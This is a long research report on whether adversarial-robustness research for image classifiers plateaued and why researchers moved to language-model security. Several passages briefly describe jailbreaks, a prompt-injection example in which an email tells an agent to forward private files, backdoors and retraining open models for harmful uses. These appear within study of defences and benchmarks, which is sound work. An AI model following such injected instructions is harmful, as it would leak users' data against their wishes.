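In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) wrote of a "past lack of progress". They blamed it largely on researchers who pursued better benchmark numbers without testing their defences rigorously. Their main evidence was the record of broken defences, including the thirteen from 2020. Their warning that a field might end up "treading water" was about research on language models, not image classifiers.

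To improve benchmarks, Schwinn and colleagues recommended public leaderboards and narrower, measurable goals, such as resistance to one type of harm at a time. They wrote that image research had clear objectives, standard datasets and generally reliable attacks, which language model research lacked.

The other paper has a stronger title. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, state in their subtitle that adversarial machine learning for language models "is not making any progress". They make a milder claim about image classifiers, calling progress slow and even the "toy" problem of small pixel changes largely unsolved after a decade.

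They argue that language models make the problem worse. Deciding whether a chatbot's answer is harmful takes judgement, unlike checking whether an image classifier gave the wrong label. The attacker can also write any text, instead of being limited to changing each pixel of an image by at most 8/255. Automated attacks on text are weaker than human ones, so a defence that withstands them may still be easy to break.

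Rando and colleagues also give the opposing case, which is that progress may look slower because researchers have moved from simplified problems to real ones, and that newer language models seem harder to attack than older ones. They reply that models may have improved in typical cases without becoming much safer in the worst case, and that nobody can currently measure the difference well.

These statements are less independent than they may appear. Carlini wrote the 2020 essay, gave the talk, and co-wrote both studies of broken defences and the paper with Rando. Tramèr co-wrote two of those three papers. Schwinn and colleagues reached their view separately, but relied partly on the same studies. The broken defences are solid evidence whoever found them, but the judgement that the field had stalled comes mostly from a few people who spent years breaking defences and so saw an unusual number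 of bad ones.

### Which complaint did each of them make?

The table separates the four complaints. A dash means that the statement takes no clear position.

| Statement | Accuracy is low | Accuracy rises slowly | Papers bring little understanding | Problem matters little in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues, 2018 | – | – | – | Yes, for security |
| Carlini, 2020 | – | Leaves it open | Yes, about broken defences | No |
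| Carlini, 2022 | – | – | No | Only in part |
| *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, 2023 | Yes | Yes | – | No |
| Debenedetti and colleagues, 2023 | Yes | Only relative to computation | – | No |
| Carlini's talk, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes, about testing | No |
| Schwinn and colleagues, 2025 | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Rando and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The complaint that accuracy is low has the most support. The best CIFAR-10 model still fails on about a quarter of the test images, and invalid images account for less than a third of those failures. Whether accuracy rises slowly depends on the dataset and the years chosen.

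Researchers who disagree about how much the field understands are partly talking about different things. As Carlini wrote in 2022, researchers now know how to define and test robustness. They also know a good deal about what raises robustness scores. Debenedetti and colleagues could predict a model's AutoAttack accuracy quite closely from a few facts about the model and its training, such as model size, loss function and whether synthetic images were used. Researchers have had less success explaining why adversarial examples exist at all, which Rando and colleagues say the field still does not fully understand.

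### Does the problem matter in practice?

Gilmer and colleagues made the most detailed case that robustness to small image changes matters little for security. They looked at more than fifty defence papers that used nearly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. They called these "toy games" and could not find a convincing real situation in which an attacker would have to follow such rules.

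They compared these rules with what real attackers do. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or add a border to avoid automatic detection, because viewers will put up with it. A spammer can design an image from scratch. A thief with a stolen phone can hold anything in front of its camera. None of these attackers needs the image to look the same as an original.

The usual example in defence papers was a stop sign with subtle changes that fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could more easily knock the sign down or cover it with a bag. A safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway, since they sometimes blow down. A classifier that resists tiny changes but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs might make the car less safe.

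The limits on pixel changes are also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is almost invisible, but it can change many pixel values by far more than 8/255. A model can therefore be robust under the standard limit and still fail on images that look unchanged to a person.

Practitioners seem to have shared some of these doubts. *Ares* (2022), which describes a system that simulates contests between attackers and defenders, reports that the standard threat model still did not motivate people who build machine learning products. It cites an earlier survey in which most organisations knew about adversarial examples, but one respondent said the subject "looks futuristic".

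Gilmer and colleagues criticized only papers that claimed to improve security. They accepted that there could be other reasons to study small changes, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) gave one in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. A classifier can beat people on ordinary images but do worse than any person after a tiny change, which suggests that it decides in a very different way from people. Robustness therefore measures a kind of progress that accuracy on ordinary images does not.

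Carlini took a similar position in Vienna. His example was a picture of a cat that a model labels as guacamole after an invisible change. Nobody would bother with that attack, he said, but it reveals a weakness that all machine learning models share. In 2022 he had also conceded that attackers often don't need to keep their changes small, and that researchers had not done enough to find better limits.

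Rando and colleagues see the problem's simplicity as a reason to keep working on it. Small pixel changes give researchers a precise goal and a way to compare methods, and a model that cannot resist them will not resist an attacker with fewer restrictions. They argue that if researchers cannot solve a problem this well defined, there is little hope of securing language models. Gilmer's criticism still weakens the case for pursuing a higher CIFAR-10 score to protect real products. He and his colleagues made it in 2018, before progress on the leaderboard slowed, so it gave researchers a reason to leave the problem that did not depend on a plateau.

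## Which robustness researchers moved on, and what reasons did they give?

Of the 16 people who wrote three of the field's central papers, only one clearly moved to mechanistic interpretability. At least three took up the robustness of language models, two still work partly on image robustness, and most of the others study something else. These researchers rarely explain the change on their own pages and profiles. Researchers outside the three teams give the fullest explanations, and slow progress is only one of the reasons they give.

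The three papers are those by Mądry and colleagues on adversarial training, by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter on randomised smoothing, and by Croce and colleagues on RobustBench. Fixing the list in advance avoids choosing people because their careers fit the idea of a plateau. Still, 16 researchers is a small sample, and people with a famous paper are freer than most to change subject.

The years in the table are approximate because they come mostly from publication dates. "Earlier subject" means the person's main subject around the time of the paper.

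| Researcher | Paper | Earlier subject | Later subject | Year of change | Kind of move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | Adversarial training | Algorithms and robustness | AI risk, reasoning models, then AI's economic effects | About 2023 | Something else |
| Aleksandar Makelov | Adversarial training | Adversarial examples and data poisoning | Mechanistic interpretability | About 2023 | Interpretability |
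| Ludwig Schmidt | Adversarial training | Robustness and generalisation | Datasets, multimodal and language models | Not established | Something else |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Adversarial training | Robustness | Generalisation, then language models | About 2020 | Something else |
| Adrian Vladu | Adversarial training | Optimisation | Optimisation | No change | Something else |
| Jeremy Cohen | Smoothing | Certified robustness | How training works | About 2020 | Something else |
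| Elan Rosenfeld | Smoothing | Certified robustness | Data that differ from the training data | About 2020 | Something else |
| Zico Kolter | Smoothing | Certified robustness | At least some work on language models | Not established | Not established |
| Francesco Croce | RobustBench | Image robustness | Models of images and text, including their robustness | About 2024 | Still partly on image robustness |
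| Maksym Andriushchenko | RobustBench | Image robustness and generalisation | Attacks on language models, then AI safety more widely | About 2024 | Language models |
| Vikash Sehwag | RobustBench | Image robustness | Safety of generative models | About 2023 | Something else |
| Edoardo Debenedetti | RobustBench | Image robustness | Security of AI agents | About 2024 | Language models |
| Nicolas Flammarion | RobustBench | Image robustness, at least in part | Attacks on language models, at least in part | About 2024 | Language models |
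| Mung Chiang | RobustBench | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Prateek Mittal | RobustBench | Image robustness, at least in part | At least some work on AI risk management | Not established | Not established |
| Matthias Hein | RobustBench | Image robustness | Robustness of models of images and text | No clear change | Still partly on image robustness |

### Makelov's route to interpretability

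Makelov did go from the Mądry paper to interpretability, but first he worked on data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. He studied defences against both data poisoning and adversarial examples as Mądry's doctoral student at MIT. His publication list has no papers between the 2018 paper and one on data poisoning in 2023. He then joined SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. His mentor was Neel Nanda, the interpretability researcher who later spoke in Vienna.

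Aleksandar Makelov's first interpretability paper in ML Anthology's publication list appeared at ICLR 2024, and another followed at ICLR 2025. ICLR submissions are due the autumn before, so he had probably changed subject by 2023. By then, five years had passed since the Mądry paper, and the CIFAR-10 record was rising again.

Both papers examine whether interpretability methods work as researchers hope. The first describes an "illusion" that can arise with a technique for finding where a network represents a piece of information. The second is about how to evaluate sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal values into features that people may be able to interpret. Makelov gives no reason for the move. Seeing so many defences fail under careful testing may have led to an interest in such questions, but this is a guess.

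### The rest of Mądry's team

The people who wrote the 2018 paper always had interests besides robustness. Vladu lists 22 main publications, and the 2018 paper is the only one on adversarial examples. Most of the others, from both before and after it, are about optimisation and algorithms. Vladu's case therefore gives no evidence about why people leave the field.

Mądry also started in algorithms research, and he and Vladu were still publishing together on network flow problems in 2020 and 2021. He took up deep learning because, as he told MIT News, "It seemed to work, but no one actually understood how and why". If he studied adversarial examples mainly to understand deep learning, a later move to another aspect of deep learning would be a smaller change than it looks.

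His later roles took him further from robustness research. In 2023 he set up OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks before release. OpenAI later moved him to a seemingly less prominent role researching reasoning, Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. The company made that decision, so it reveals little about his own preferences. He has since left OpenAI to work on the economic effects of AI, according to AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI*, a short summary of a report in The Verge.

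Tsipras changed direction unusually early. A public list of his papers, *Dimitris Tsipras*, has eight titles from 2019, all on robustness or attacks. The five from 2020 are instead about reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and flaws in image datasets. He returned to robustness in his 2021 thesis, *Learning Through the Lens of Robustness*, but in 2022 he co-wrote a paper on how language models learn from examples in a prompt. He is also one of many people credited on the 2024 safety report for OpenAI's o1 model. His shift began before the record flattened in October 2020, so the flattening cannot have started it.

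Schmidt worked on robustness until at least 2019. He worked with Mądry and Tsipras on *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* in 2018, and a year later co-wrote the paper by Carmon and colleagues that set the 2019 CIFAR-10 record with extra images. His research now centres on datasets, reliable generalisation, and models of images and language, according to Stanford University's profile *Ludwig Schmidt*. His group helped create LAION-5B, a very large public collection of images with captions.

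Schmidt's move from robustness to datasets looks fairly continuous, since he had found that robust models need more data and went on to build larger datasets. Stanford Data Science reports in *Meet New SDS Faculty Ludwig Schmidt at the Causal Science Center Conference* that he held research positions at Anthropic before joining Stanford. It is unclear what year robustness stopped being one of his main subjects.

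### The smoothing team

Jeremy Cohen left certified robustness soon after his success with randomised smoothing, the first method to give useful guarantees on ImageNet. Other researchers quickly improved its results, but his next major paper, at ICLR 2021, was about how gradient descent behaves during training.

Gradient descent changes a network's parameters in small steps that should reduce the loss. In a simple bowl-shaped problem, the steps overshoot and grow if the curvature of the bowl exceeds

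2 / step size

With a step size of 0.01, the limit is 200. Cohen and colleagues found that real networks tend to reach this limit during training and then hover just above it. The loss moves up and down from step to step but still falls over longer periods, which the simple theory doesn't predict.

Cohen still works on optimisation in deep learning, and has done so at the Flatiron Institute since August 2024, according to the Simons Foundation's profile *Jeremy Cohen, Ph.D*. He says he wants to turn deep learning from a kind of alchemy into a mature engineering discipline. This explains his interest in optimisation, but he does not say that he found robustness disappointing.

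Rosenfeld made a similar change at about the same time. ML Anthology's *Rosenfeld, Elan* lists a 2020 paper on guarantees against attackers who alter training labels. From 2021 his papers deal mainly with distribution shift, where a model is used on data that differ from its training data without an attacker having changed them. For example, a system trained on scans from one hospital may do worse on scans from another. He still studied when models fail on unfamiliar inputs, but no longer assumed a worst-case attacker. He has not publicly stated a reason for the change.

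Kolter, one of Cohen's doctoral advisers, is harder to classify. He now advises Alexander Robey, a postdoctoral researcher who studies jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to do things its developers trained it to refuse. This connects Kolter's group with the robustness of language models, but it doesn't show what his main subject is or when it changed.

### From RobustBench to JailbreakBench

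Five of the eight members of the RobustBench team carried much of their approach over to language models. In 2024, Andriushchenko, Croce, Debenedetti, Flammarion and Sehwag co-wrote JailbreakBench with seven others, according to dblp, a computer science bibliography. JailbreakBench is a public benchmark with a common way to test attacks on language models, much as RobustBench is for image classifiers.

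Debenedetti's change of topic is the easiest to place in time. In December 2023 he and his colleagues were still publishing on CIFAR-10 and calling for new methods. In 2024 he co-wrote JailbreakBench and AgentDojo. AgentDojo tests AI agents against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email asking it to forward private files. He now works at an AI security company.

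CaMeL, one of Debenedetti's later projects, aims to guarantee security by tracking how data move through an agent's actions. It relies on controls around the language model, so the model itself doesn't have to resist every malicious instruction. This approach is less useful for an image classifier, because the attacker wants to change the label itself. Debenedetti's dissatisfaction with image defences may have influenced his move, but he does not give it as the reason.

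Andriushchenko has moved further from the original problem. His 2024 doctoral thesis, *Understanding generalization and robustness in modern deep learning*, covered how to measure and improve resistance to adversarial examples. He, Croce and Flammarion then published a study of simple jailbreaks at ICLR 2025. His Tübingen research group is called "AI Safety and Alignment", according to Tübingen AI Center's *New Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen*.

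According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the group's aims include testing frontier models and informing the public about their risks. MATS's page *Maksym Andriushchenko* lists seven priorities for students who want to work with him, including new alignment methods and the risks of automating AI research. (MATS is the current name of the programme that Makelov attended.) Robustness to adversarial examples is not one of the seven priorities. This suggests that he considers other safety problems more pressing, although the page contains no comparison with image robustness.

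At ICLR 2022, Sehwag and colleagues reported that images from diffusion models made adversarial training much more effective. Such images later raised the CIFAR-10 record. That year he also studied how diffusion models generate unusual images, and in 2023 he helped show that they can memorise and reproduce pictures from their training data. He now leads work at Sony AI on the safety and usefulness of large generative models. The order of the papers suggests that he first used diffusion models as a tool for robustness research and then became interested in the models themselves. If so, he moved on because of progress in robustness, since his method had worked.

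The evidence is thinner for the team's other members. Mittal co-wrote the paper behind the 2022 ImageNet record. dblp also lists him as a co-author of *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024), but one paper is not enough to establish that he changed subjects.

### Zhanhao Hu's account of leaving image robustness

Few researchers have described such a change as openly as Zhanhao Hu, who is not connected with the LipNeXt paper by Hu and colleagues. In *My Research Journey Part 1*, he explains his moves into robustness in 2017, from digital images to physical objects in 2020, and to language models after 2022.

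He began his doctorate at Tsinghua University hoping to learn why adversarial examples exist and how to prevent them. Human vision resists small pixel changes, so he talked to neuroscientists and tried to build classifiers that worked more like the brain. None of his designs became much more robust under strong attacks. For more than two years he published hardly anything, and he calls this the lowest point of his research career. He concluded that adding biological features to existing models would not be enough, because the problem lay in how models learn.

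Hu therefore moved away from digital images partly because his own progress was slow. Between 2017 and 2020, while he was struggling, the CIFAR-10 record rose by more than 20 percentage points. Almost all of that rise came from adversarial training, better training settings and more images, so a researcher looking for a different kind of defence could reasonably have felt stuck.

He also says that small changes to digital images were a "toy setting" that did little direct harm, so in 2020 he turned to attacks in the physical world, such as wearing a printed pattern that hides a person from a camera system. Testing systems that people use gave him a clear goal and new questions, and two of the resulting papers were chosen for oral presentations at leading conferences. But he came to think that such attacks drew attention to the problem without bringing a solution closer.

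Hu says he made the last move because language models presented a more immediate problem. He began working on jailbreaks and prompt injection as a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley, and he writes that many people in related fields made the same change. He did not expect the new subject to be easier. He thinks researchers are again proposing defences that stronger attacks soon break.

In a second essay, *Review and Outlook*, Hu's main criticism of image robustness research is that it became an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people make it their target. Robust accuracy was supposed to reveal flaws in how models learn, but researchers trained models directly to raise it. Hu considers adversarial training the only effective defence, but argues that it taught researchers little about larger or different changes to the input, or about language models.

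This criticism would apply even if the scores had kept rising. If someone trained a CIFAR-10 model that reached 90% at 8/255 just by using far more computation, Hu would presumably count it as an engineering success that left his main question, why models are fragile, unanswered. He distinguishes that question from the task of making a particular model fit for use, and he thinks image research should have given it more weight.

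The work on synthetic images and scaling showed how robustness depends on data, and the large ImageNet models show that adversarial training works well beyond small images, so the claim that it taught researchers little is too strong. But these findings mostly concern how to get a higher score and do not provide the general explanation Hu was looking for.

Hu mentions mechanistic interpretability as one way to find such an explanation, along with research on causality and on models of how the world works. He hopes that seeing how a network's internal parts represent truth might help researchers design more robust models. He recommends interpretability as a direction for the field, but his own published work after 2022 has been on attacks against language models.

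His essays are better evidence of the reasons he gives for moving on than of what exactly caused him to do so. He wrote them years after the events, when he already believed that the field needed a new approach to learning, and people tend to describe their past decisions as more orderly than they were. He also volunteered his story, so it isn't evidence of how common such reasons are.

### Carlini's shift away from breaking defences

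In an early 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, Carlini said that breaking image defences had become so familiar that he was "not developing new science" when he did it. This suggests that he left image robustness for that reason, rather than because defences had stopped improving, as his talk of a plateau in 2024 might imply.

He described the work as matching each new defence to a list of ones he had broken before. If its gradients had shrunk to zero, for example, he would correct them and then run an ordinary attack. He spent an hour or two on the defence he had shown in Vienna, which he broke by changing one character.

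Carlini estimated that only two or three of his papers in 2024 focused on breaking particular defences. He spent most of his time studying what kinds of attack are possible, how vulnerable real systems are, and what models reveal about their training data. The interviewer counted 21 papers with his name on them that year, but Carlini said he considered only about three his own and mainly advised on the others.

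One of the papers about broken defences concerned attempts to stop users from retraining downloadable language models for harmful purposes, such as help with biological weapons. Carlini advised students who showed that users could still retrain the models. He said that the general lessons from adversarial examples carried over, but many of the techniques had to be new, and the students needed much more work than he had needed to break the image defence.

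The contrast suggests that one reason to work on newer systems is that a researcher who is good at attacks learns more from attacking them. Carlini did not say this himself. If this inference is right, familiarity with the attacks contributed to the move, along with the lack of better defences. He still enjoyed breaking image defences, and gave that as the main reason he had broken so many.

In the same interview he explained why even a respectable robustness score may not impress a security researcher. If a model has 70% robust accuracy, an attacker who tries four unrelated images has a good chance of success with at least one:

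1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76, or 76%

At the current CIFAR-10 record of 73.71%, an attacker who tries repeatedly still has about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. The few points that researchers gain in a good year hardly change that chance. The calculation assumes that one success is enough and that failed attempts have little consequence for the attacker, which is often true for someone trying to get past an automatic filter.

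### Why Redwood Research stopped

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has said most plainly that slow progress led it to end a project. The project used adversarial training on text instead of images. Redwood trained a classifier to recognise passages of fiction in which someone gets hurt, and people searched for such passages that it missed.

An adviser to the work later explained that it had two ambitious goals. One was to allow an unrestricted attacker, who could submit any input, not just slightly altered versions of existing ones. The other was to let human judgement define what counted as failure, which is harder to specify than a wrong label on a CIFAR-10 image. Redwood cared mostly about the first goal, and the adviser thought attempting both at once was a mistake.

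The project produced a NeurIPS paper, so it was a success by academic standards. According to the adviser, the reviewers seemed most interested in the use of human judgement, the goal that mattered less to Redwood. The team then tried several simpler problems with unrestricted attackers. It stopped after several months of less progress than it wanted.

The adviser did not regret the decision to stop and thought the team should have made it after one or two months. Part of the delay came from the team's unfamiliarity with earlier research. The team spent a few weeks on what turned out to be a standard problem with misleading gradients, which robustness researchers had been dealing with since at least 2018.

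Redwood's experience supports the idea that researchers leave when work goes badly, but it is weak evidence about the CIFAR-10 plateau. The team had chosen an attacker that was much harder to defend against, and it judged the project by its own results. The adviser still defended the original choice, saying that most research projects are too cautious and that this one had seemed about ambitious enough at the start.

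### People who stayed

Croce is the clearest example of a researcher who broadened his work without leaving adversarial robustness. He developed AutoAttack and RobustBench during the doctorate he finished in 2023. He now studies models that combine images and text, including their resistance to jailbreaks and to backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave). He also studies whether these models' ratings of image similarity match people's.

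That second interest helps explain why images still matter to him. An adversarial example is a picture that a model and a person interpret differently, and Aalto University's *The research puzzle of when humans and AI don't see eye to eye* presents his work on attacks and on human perception together. His stated aim is to improve how models combine different kinds of data, so image robustness has become part of a larger question for him.

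Croce's recent papers cover both jailbreaking and image robustness. Aalto University's profile *Francesco Croce* lists the jailbreaking study with Andriushchenko and Flammarion, and a 2025 paper with Hein and two others on robust versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions. The four found that these versions can be better at judging how similar two images look. Croce and Hein also worked together on the robust ImageNet models of 2023, so Hein has evidently continued with image robustness too, although he may have other main interests.

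Some of the teams behind recent records have also continued working on robustness. Two members of Bartoldson's team helped write the 2025 study of longer reasoning by McDonald and colleagues. Huang and colleagues were still improving CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers in 2026. These researchers do not explain in their papers why they stayed. Several recent teams had far more computation or training data than earlier ones, though, which may have made progress seem more possible to them than to researchers with a single GPU.

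Rando and colleagues have made the most explicit argument for continuing to work on small pixel changes, but some of them now work mainly on other problems. Tramèr, a co-author of that argument and Debenedetti's doctoral adviser, has written at least seven papers with Debenedetti on language models and agents since 2024.

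## Was it slow progress that moved them?

Slow progress was probably not the main reason. Most of the moves that can be dated came in 2023 and 2024, when the CIFAR-10 record was rising again, and most of those were to language models. This suggests that the appeal of language models mattered more than a plateau. Slow progress may have discouraged some work in 2021 and 2022, but the counts for those years are too small to tell. Nobody seems to have published a study that follows robustness researchers as they changed subjects, so the evidence comes from counts of papers, studies of neighbouring fields and a few careers.

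### Four explanations and their predictions

| Explanation | When people would leave | Where they would go | Other vision fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress pushed them out | Mostly between late 2020 and early 2023, when the record hardly rose | Any subject where results came faster | Fields still making progress would keep their people |
| Language models pulled them away | Mostly after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 | Language models | They would lose people too, whatever their progress |
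| Researchers doubted the threat model | From 2018, when Gilmer and colleagues made the case against it | More realistic attacks | Little effect |
| Ordinary turnover | At a steady rate, often on graduating or changing jobs | Many different subjects | Similar losses, with newcomers filling the gaps |

These explanations overlap. A student who doubts that small pixel changes matter might stay in the field until graduation, then switch to language models because companies are hiring. Testing their predictions can suggest which influence was strongest, but it can't rule out the others.

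### When did they leave?

Publication records show roughly when ten of the 16 researchers behind the field's three central papers changed subject. Three moved around 2020, three around 2023 and four around 2024. None of the ten moved in 2021 or 2022, which made up most of the period when the CIFAR-10 record barely changed.

That counts against slow progress as the main cause, though not decisively. Papers appear months after their authors choose a subject, so some of the 2023 moves may reflect decisions made in 2022. The four moves in 2024 also amount to one event, since all four people were on the RobustBench team and worked together on JailbreakBench.

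The RobustBench leaderboard shows a different pattern. The table sorts its 98 CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models by the year of the conference, journal or preprint named in each entry. Many papers contributed several models, so the number of papers better indicates how many teams took part.

| Year | Models | Papers | Rise in the record, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 2019 | 18 | 18 | 15.49 |
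| 2020 | 25 | 21 | 6.34 |
| 2021 | 23 | 11 | 0.69 |
| 2022 (ChatGPT appeared on 30 November) | 17 | 8 | 0 |
| 2023 | 4 | 3 | 4.51 |
| 2024 | 10 | 6 | 2.64 |
| 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2026, to April | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The number of papers fell from 21 in 2020 to 8 in 2022, before ChatGPT could have had any effect. This is the best evidence that researchers left because progress was slow. But the leaderboard only opened in 2020, and Croce and Hein had already tested more than 50 existing models by then, so the figures for 2019 and 2020 probably include a backlog. Without those two years, the fall before ChatGPT is only from 11 papers to 8.

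The number of papers fell from 19 in 2021 and 2022 to 9 in 2023 and 2024. That drop could be chance. If each of the 28 papers had been equally likely to appear in either pair of years, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9% of the time. There have been no entries since then, which is much harder to explain by chance.

Two literature reviews add limited evidence. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) covers 53 publications about attacks on models that use tables of data instead of images. The number of publications rose from 2018 to 2021 and then levelled off, also before ChatGPT's release. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) counts the attack and defence papers that survey articles cite. Both counts fall after 2022, but the paper warns against reading this as a real decline, because surveys take a long time to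 write and miss recent work.

Language models were probably not the main reason the number of new leaderboard papers fell in 2021 and 2022, because they were still a small subject then. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five leading AI conferences. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model", and in 2022 these were under 4% of the total. The number rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025, or almost 19%. Language models were a far stronger attraction by the time the RobustBench team changed subject.

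### Where did they go?

Five of the seven researchers who moved in 2023 and 2024 took up language models or models that combine text and images. Of the other two, one took up image generators and the other interpretability. The three who left in about 2020 each took up a different subject. Those early moves look like ordinary turnover, while the later ones look more like a shared response to a new subject.

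If researchers had moved mainly because progress was slow, language models would have been an odd choice. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that language models are even harder to defend than image classifiers. One reason is that companies change these models without announcing it, so a researcher may be unable to repeat last month's test.

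Rando and colleagues also report an opposing view, that defending against jailbreaks may be simpler because a defence only has to prevent certain behaviour in every context, not give every possible image its correct label. A new subject also offers quick publications to people who are good at attacks, even if nobody finds a lasting defence. That could have attracted researchers tired of working for half a point on CIFAR-10, so slow progress could still have been a motive for moving to language models.

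Doubts about the threat model fit researchers' choice of new problems quite well, since jailbreaks and prompt injection affect products that many people use. The timing fits less well. Gilmer and colleagues published their criticism in 2018, yet the leaderboard has 39 papers from the following two years. The doubts may have mattered more once language models offered a realistic alternative. If so, they added to the appeal of working on language models.

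### Did they leave robustness or only the benchmark?

Many researchers stopped working on small pixel changes but kept working on adversarial attacks. The best evidence that the wider subject survived is Carlini's list of papers on adversarial examples. It had more than 1,000 papers according to his reading guide (Carlini, 2018), last updated in November 2019. In his Vienna talk in July 2024, he gave a total of more than 9,000. The list had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*.

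A group at Waseda University has continued Carlini's list. The group trained a program on the original list to recognise similar papers by their wording, and adds any new preprint that the program scores at 40% or higher. In a test on papers held back from training, the program almost always ranked a paper from Carlini's list above one that was not on it.

These totals do not give a count for each year, but they do give average rates.

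| Period | Papers added | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 to July 2024 | about 8,000 | about 1,700 |
| July 2024 to September 2025 | about 4,700 | about 4,000 |
| September 2025 to August 2026 | 2,806 | about 2,900 |

The peak in the middle row may not be real. Carlini's first two totals are rounded, and if he already had 10,000 papers in July 2024, the middle rate drops to about 3,200 a year. The change of method in September 2025 makes the last row hard to compare with the others. Still, 2,900 papers a year is well above the average for 2019 to 2024, so there is no sign that researchers are abandoning the subject.

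Adversarial robustness may still have become a smaller share of AI research. The five conferences Khanbayov and Kurban covered had twice as many papers in 2025 as their yearly average for 2020 to 2024, while the list of adversarial examples papers grew about 70% faster.

The papers' topics have changed too. Waseda University lists 226 papers for August 2026. Judging by their titles, about 15 of the 50 highest-scoring papers and about half of the next 30 concern language models or models that combine language with vision. Most of the rest deal with topics such as object detectors, malware and face recognition. Only a few are about training image classifiers to resist attack.

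The same list shows that researchers can move to other problems without leaving adversarial robustness completely. It includes a paper on fooling thermal cameras that detect people, co-written by Zhanhao Hu, who has described his move to language models.

### Did other vision fields lose people too?

Computer vision as a whole kept growing. CVPR, the largest vision conference in Khanbayov and Kurban's data, accepted 2,070 papers in 2022 and 2,862 in 2025. *How Does Research Evolve?* (Muntakim, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared the number of papers on different topics in 2022 to 2024 with the number in 2019 to 2021. Three of the five fastest-growing topics were in vision, including one centred on diffusion models that grew 2.7 times. The five that declined most were all in general machine learning. They included fairness, down 42%, and offline reinforcement learning (in which a model learns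 from recorded decisions), down 35%.

Muntakim and colleagues aimed for about 1,500 papers per research community per year, so their ratios partly reflect sampling. They did not separate out adversarial robustness, which belongs to both vision and machine learning.

Some vision topics shrank without any obvious lack of progress. Neural radiance fields, which reconstruct a 3D scene from photographs, peaked at 31 CVPR papers in 2023. They declined as Gaussian splatting, a newer technique for the same task, rose to about 38 papers in 2025. Researchers evidently left for a better method. 3D object detection also peaked in about 2023.

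But few of these vision researchers seem to have moved to language models. Khanbayov and Kurban found about 70 CVPR papers in 2025 on models that combine vision and language, or 2.4% of the total, although their keywords probably miss some. Diffusion models drew far more work, with 2,101 papers across the five conferences that year. So researchers did not leave every vision field for language models. Language models may have attracted robustness researchers more strongly because skill in attacking one kind of model is useful against another.

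Use of the keyword "robustness" at the five conferences grew modestly and unevenly. Since the total number of papers more than doubled between 2022 and 2025, the keyword's share probably fell. This was common among established topics. Offline reinforcement learning never exceeded 1.6 times its 2022 level, and contrastive learning, which trains models by comparing examples, reached 2.1 times. The keyword is only a rough guide to adversarial robustness because it also covers other kinds, such as resistance to bad weather in photographs.

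Researchers in natural language processing also changed where they published. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) found that the share of their papers at the field's own conferences fell from about 80% in 2020 to 63% in 2025, while the share at general machine learning conferences reached 31%. The change began between 2020 and 2022. Publishing at a different conference isn't the same as changing subject, but it does show that a field already working on language was unsettled in the same years.

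*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) reports that scientists in general, not just AI researchers, entered more new fields after 2022 and spread their work more widely. Some robustness researchers would therefore probably have changed subject even if their field had been thriving.

### Did the departures cause the plateau?

The move to other problems could also have caused the plateau. If researchers left for other reasons, fewer people would have been trying to raise the best scores, which would then have levelled off.

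A loss of researchers does not explain the first flat period. The 19 leaderboard papers of 2021 and 2022 raised the CIFAR-10 record by 0.69 points, and the 9 papers of 2023 and 2024 raised it by 7.15. Better synthetic images and more computation mattered more than the number of teams. The RobustBench team was also still contributing in 2022, when its members helped write two of that year's eight leaderboard papers. No record-setting CIFAR-10 paper came from that team, so its later move to language models did not remove the people who had been setting records.

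The argument is stronger for the period since 2024, because researchers kept publishing results that nobody added to the leaderboard. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* reports 50.59% under AutoAttack for WideResNet-34-10, the best-known architecture it tests, and the fast-trained model in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* scores about the same. Both would rank low on RobustBench, but many entries there have lower scores.

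Other missing results may have been ineligible. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) reports 67.53% robust accuracy, but it tested its defence with an attack that averages over random choices. This suggests that the defence is randomised, and RobustBench bars randomised defences. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) cleans each image before classifying it, and RobustBench also excludes some defences of this kind.

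The results missing from the leaderboard matter much more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Wang, Li and colleagues' unlisted model is far above the listed ImageNet record, so progress there only appeared to stop in 2024 because the leaderboard was incomplete. Wu and colleagues' model is only about a point above the listed CIFAR-10 record, so adding it would leave most of the slowdown there.

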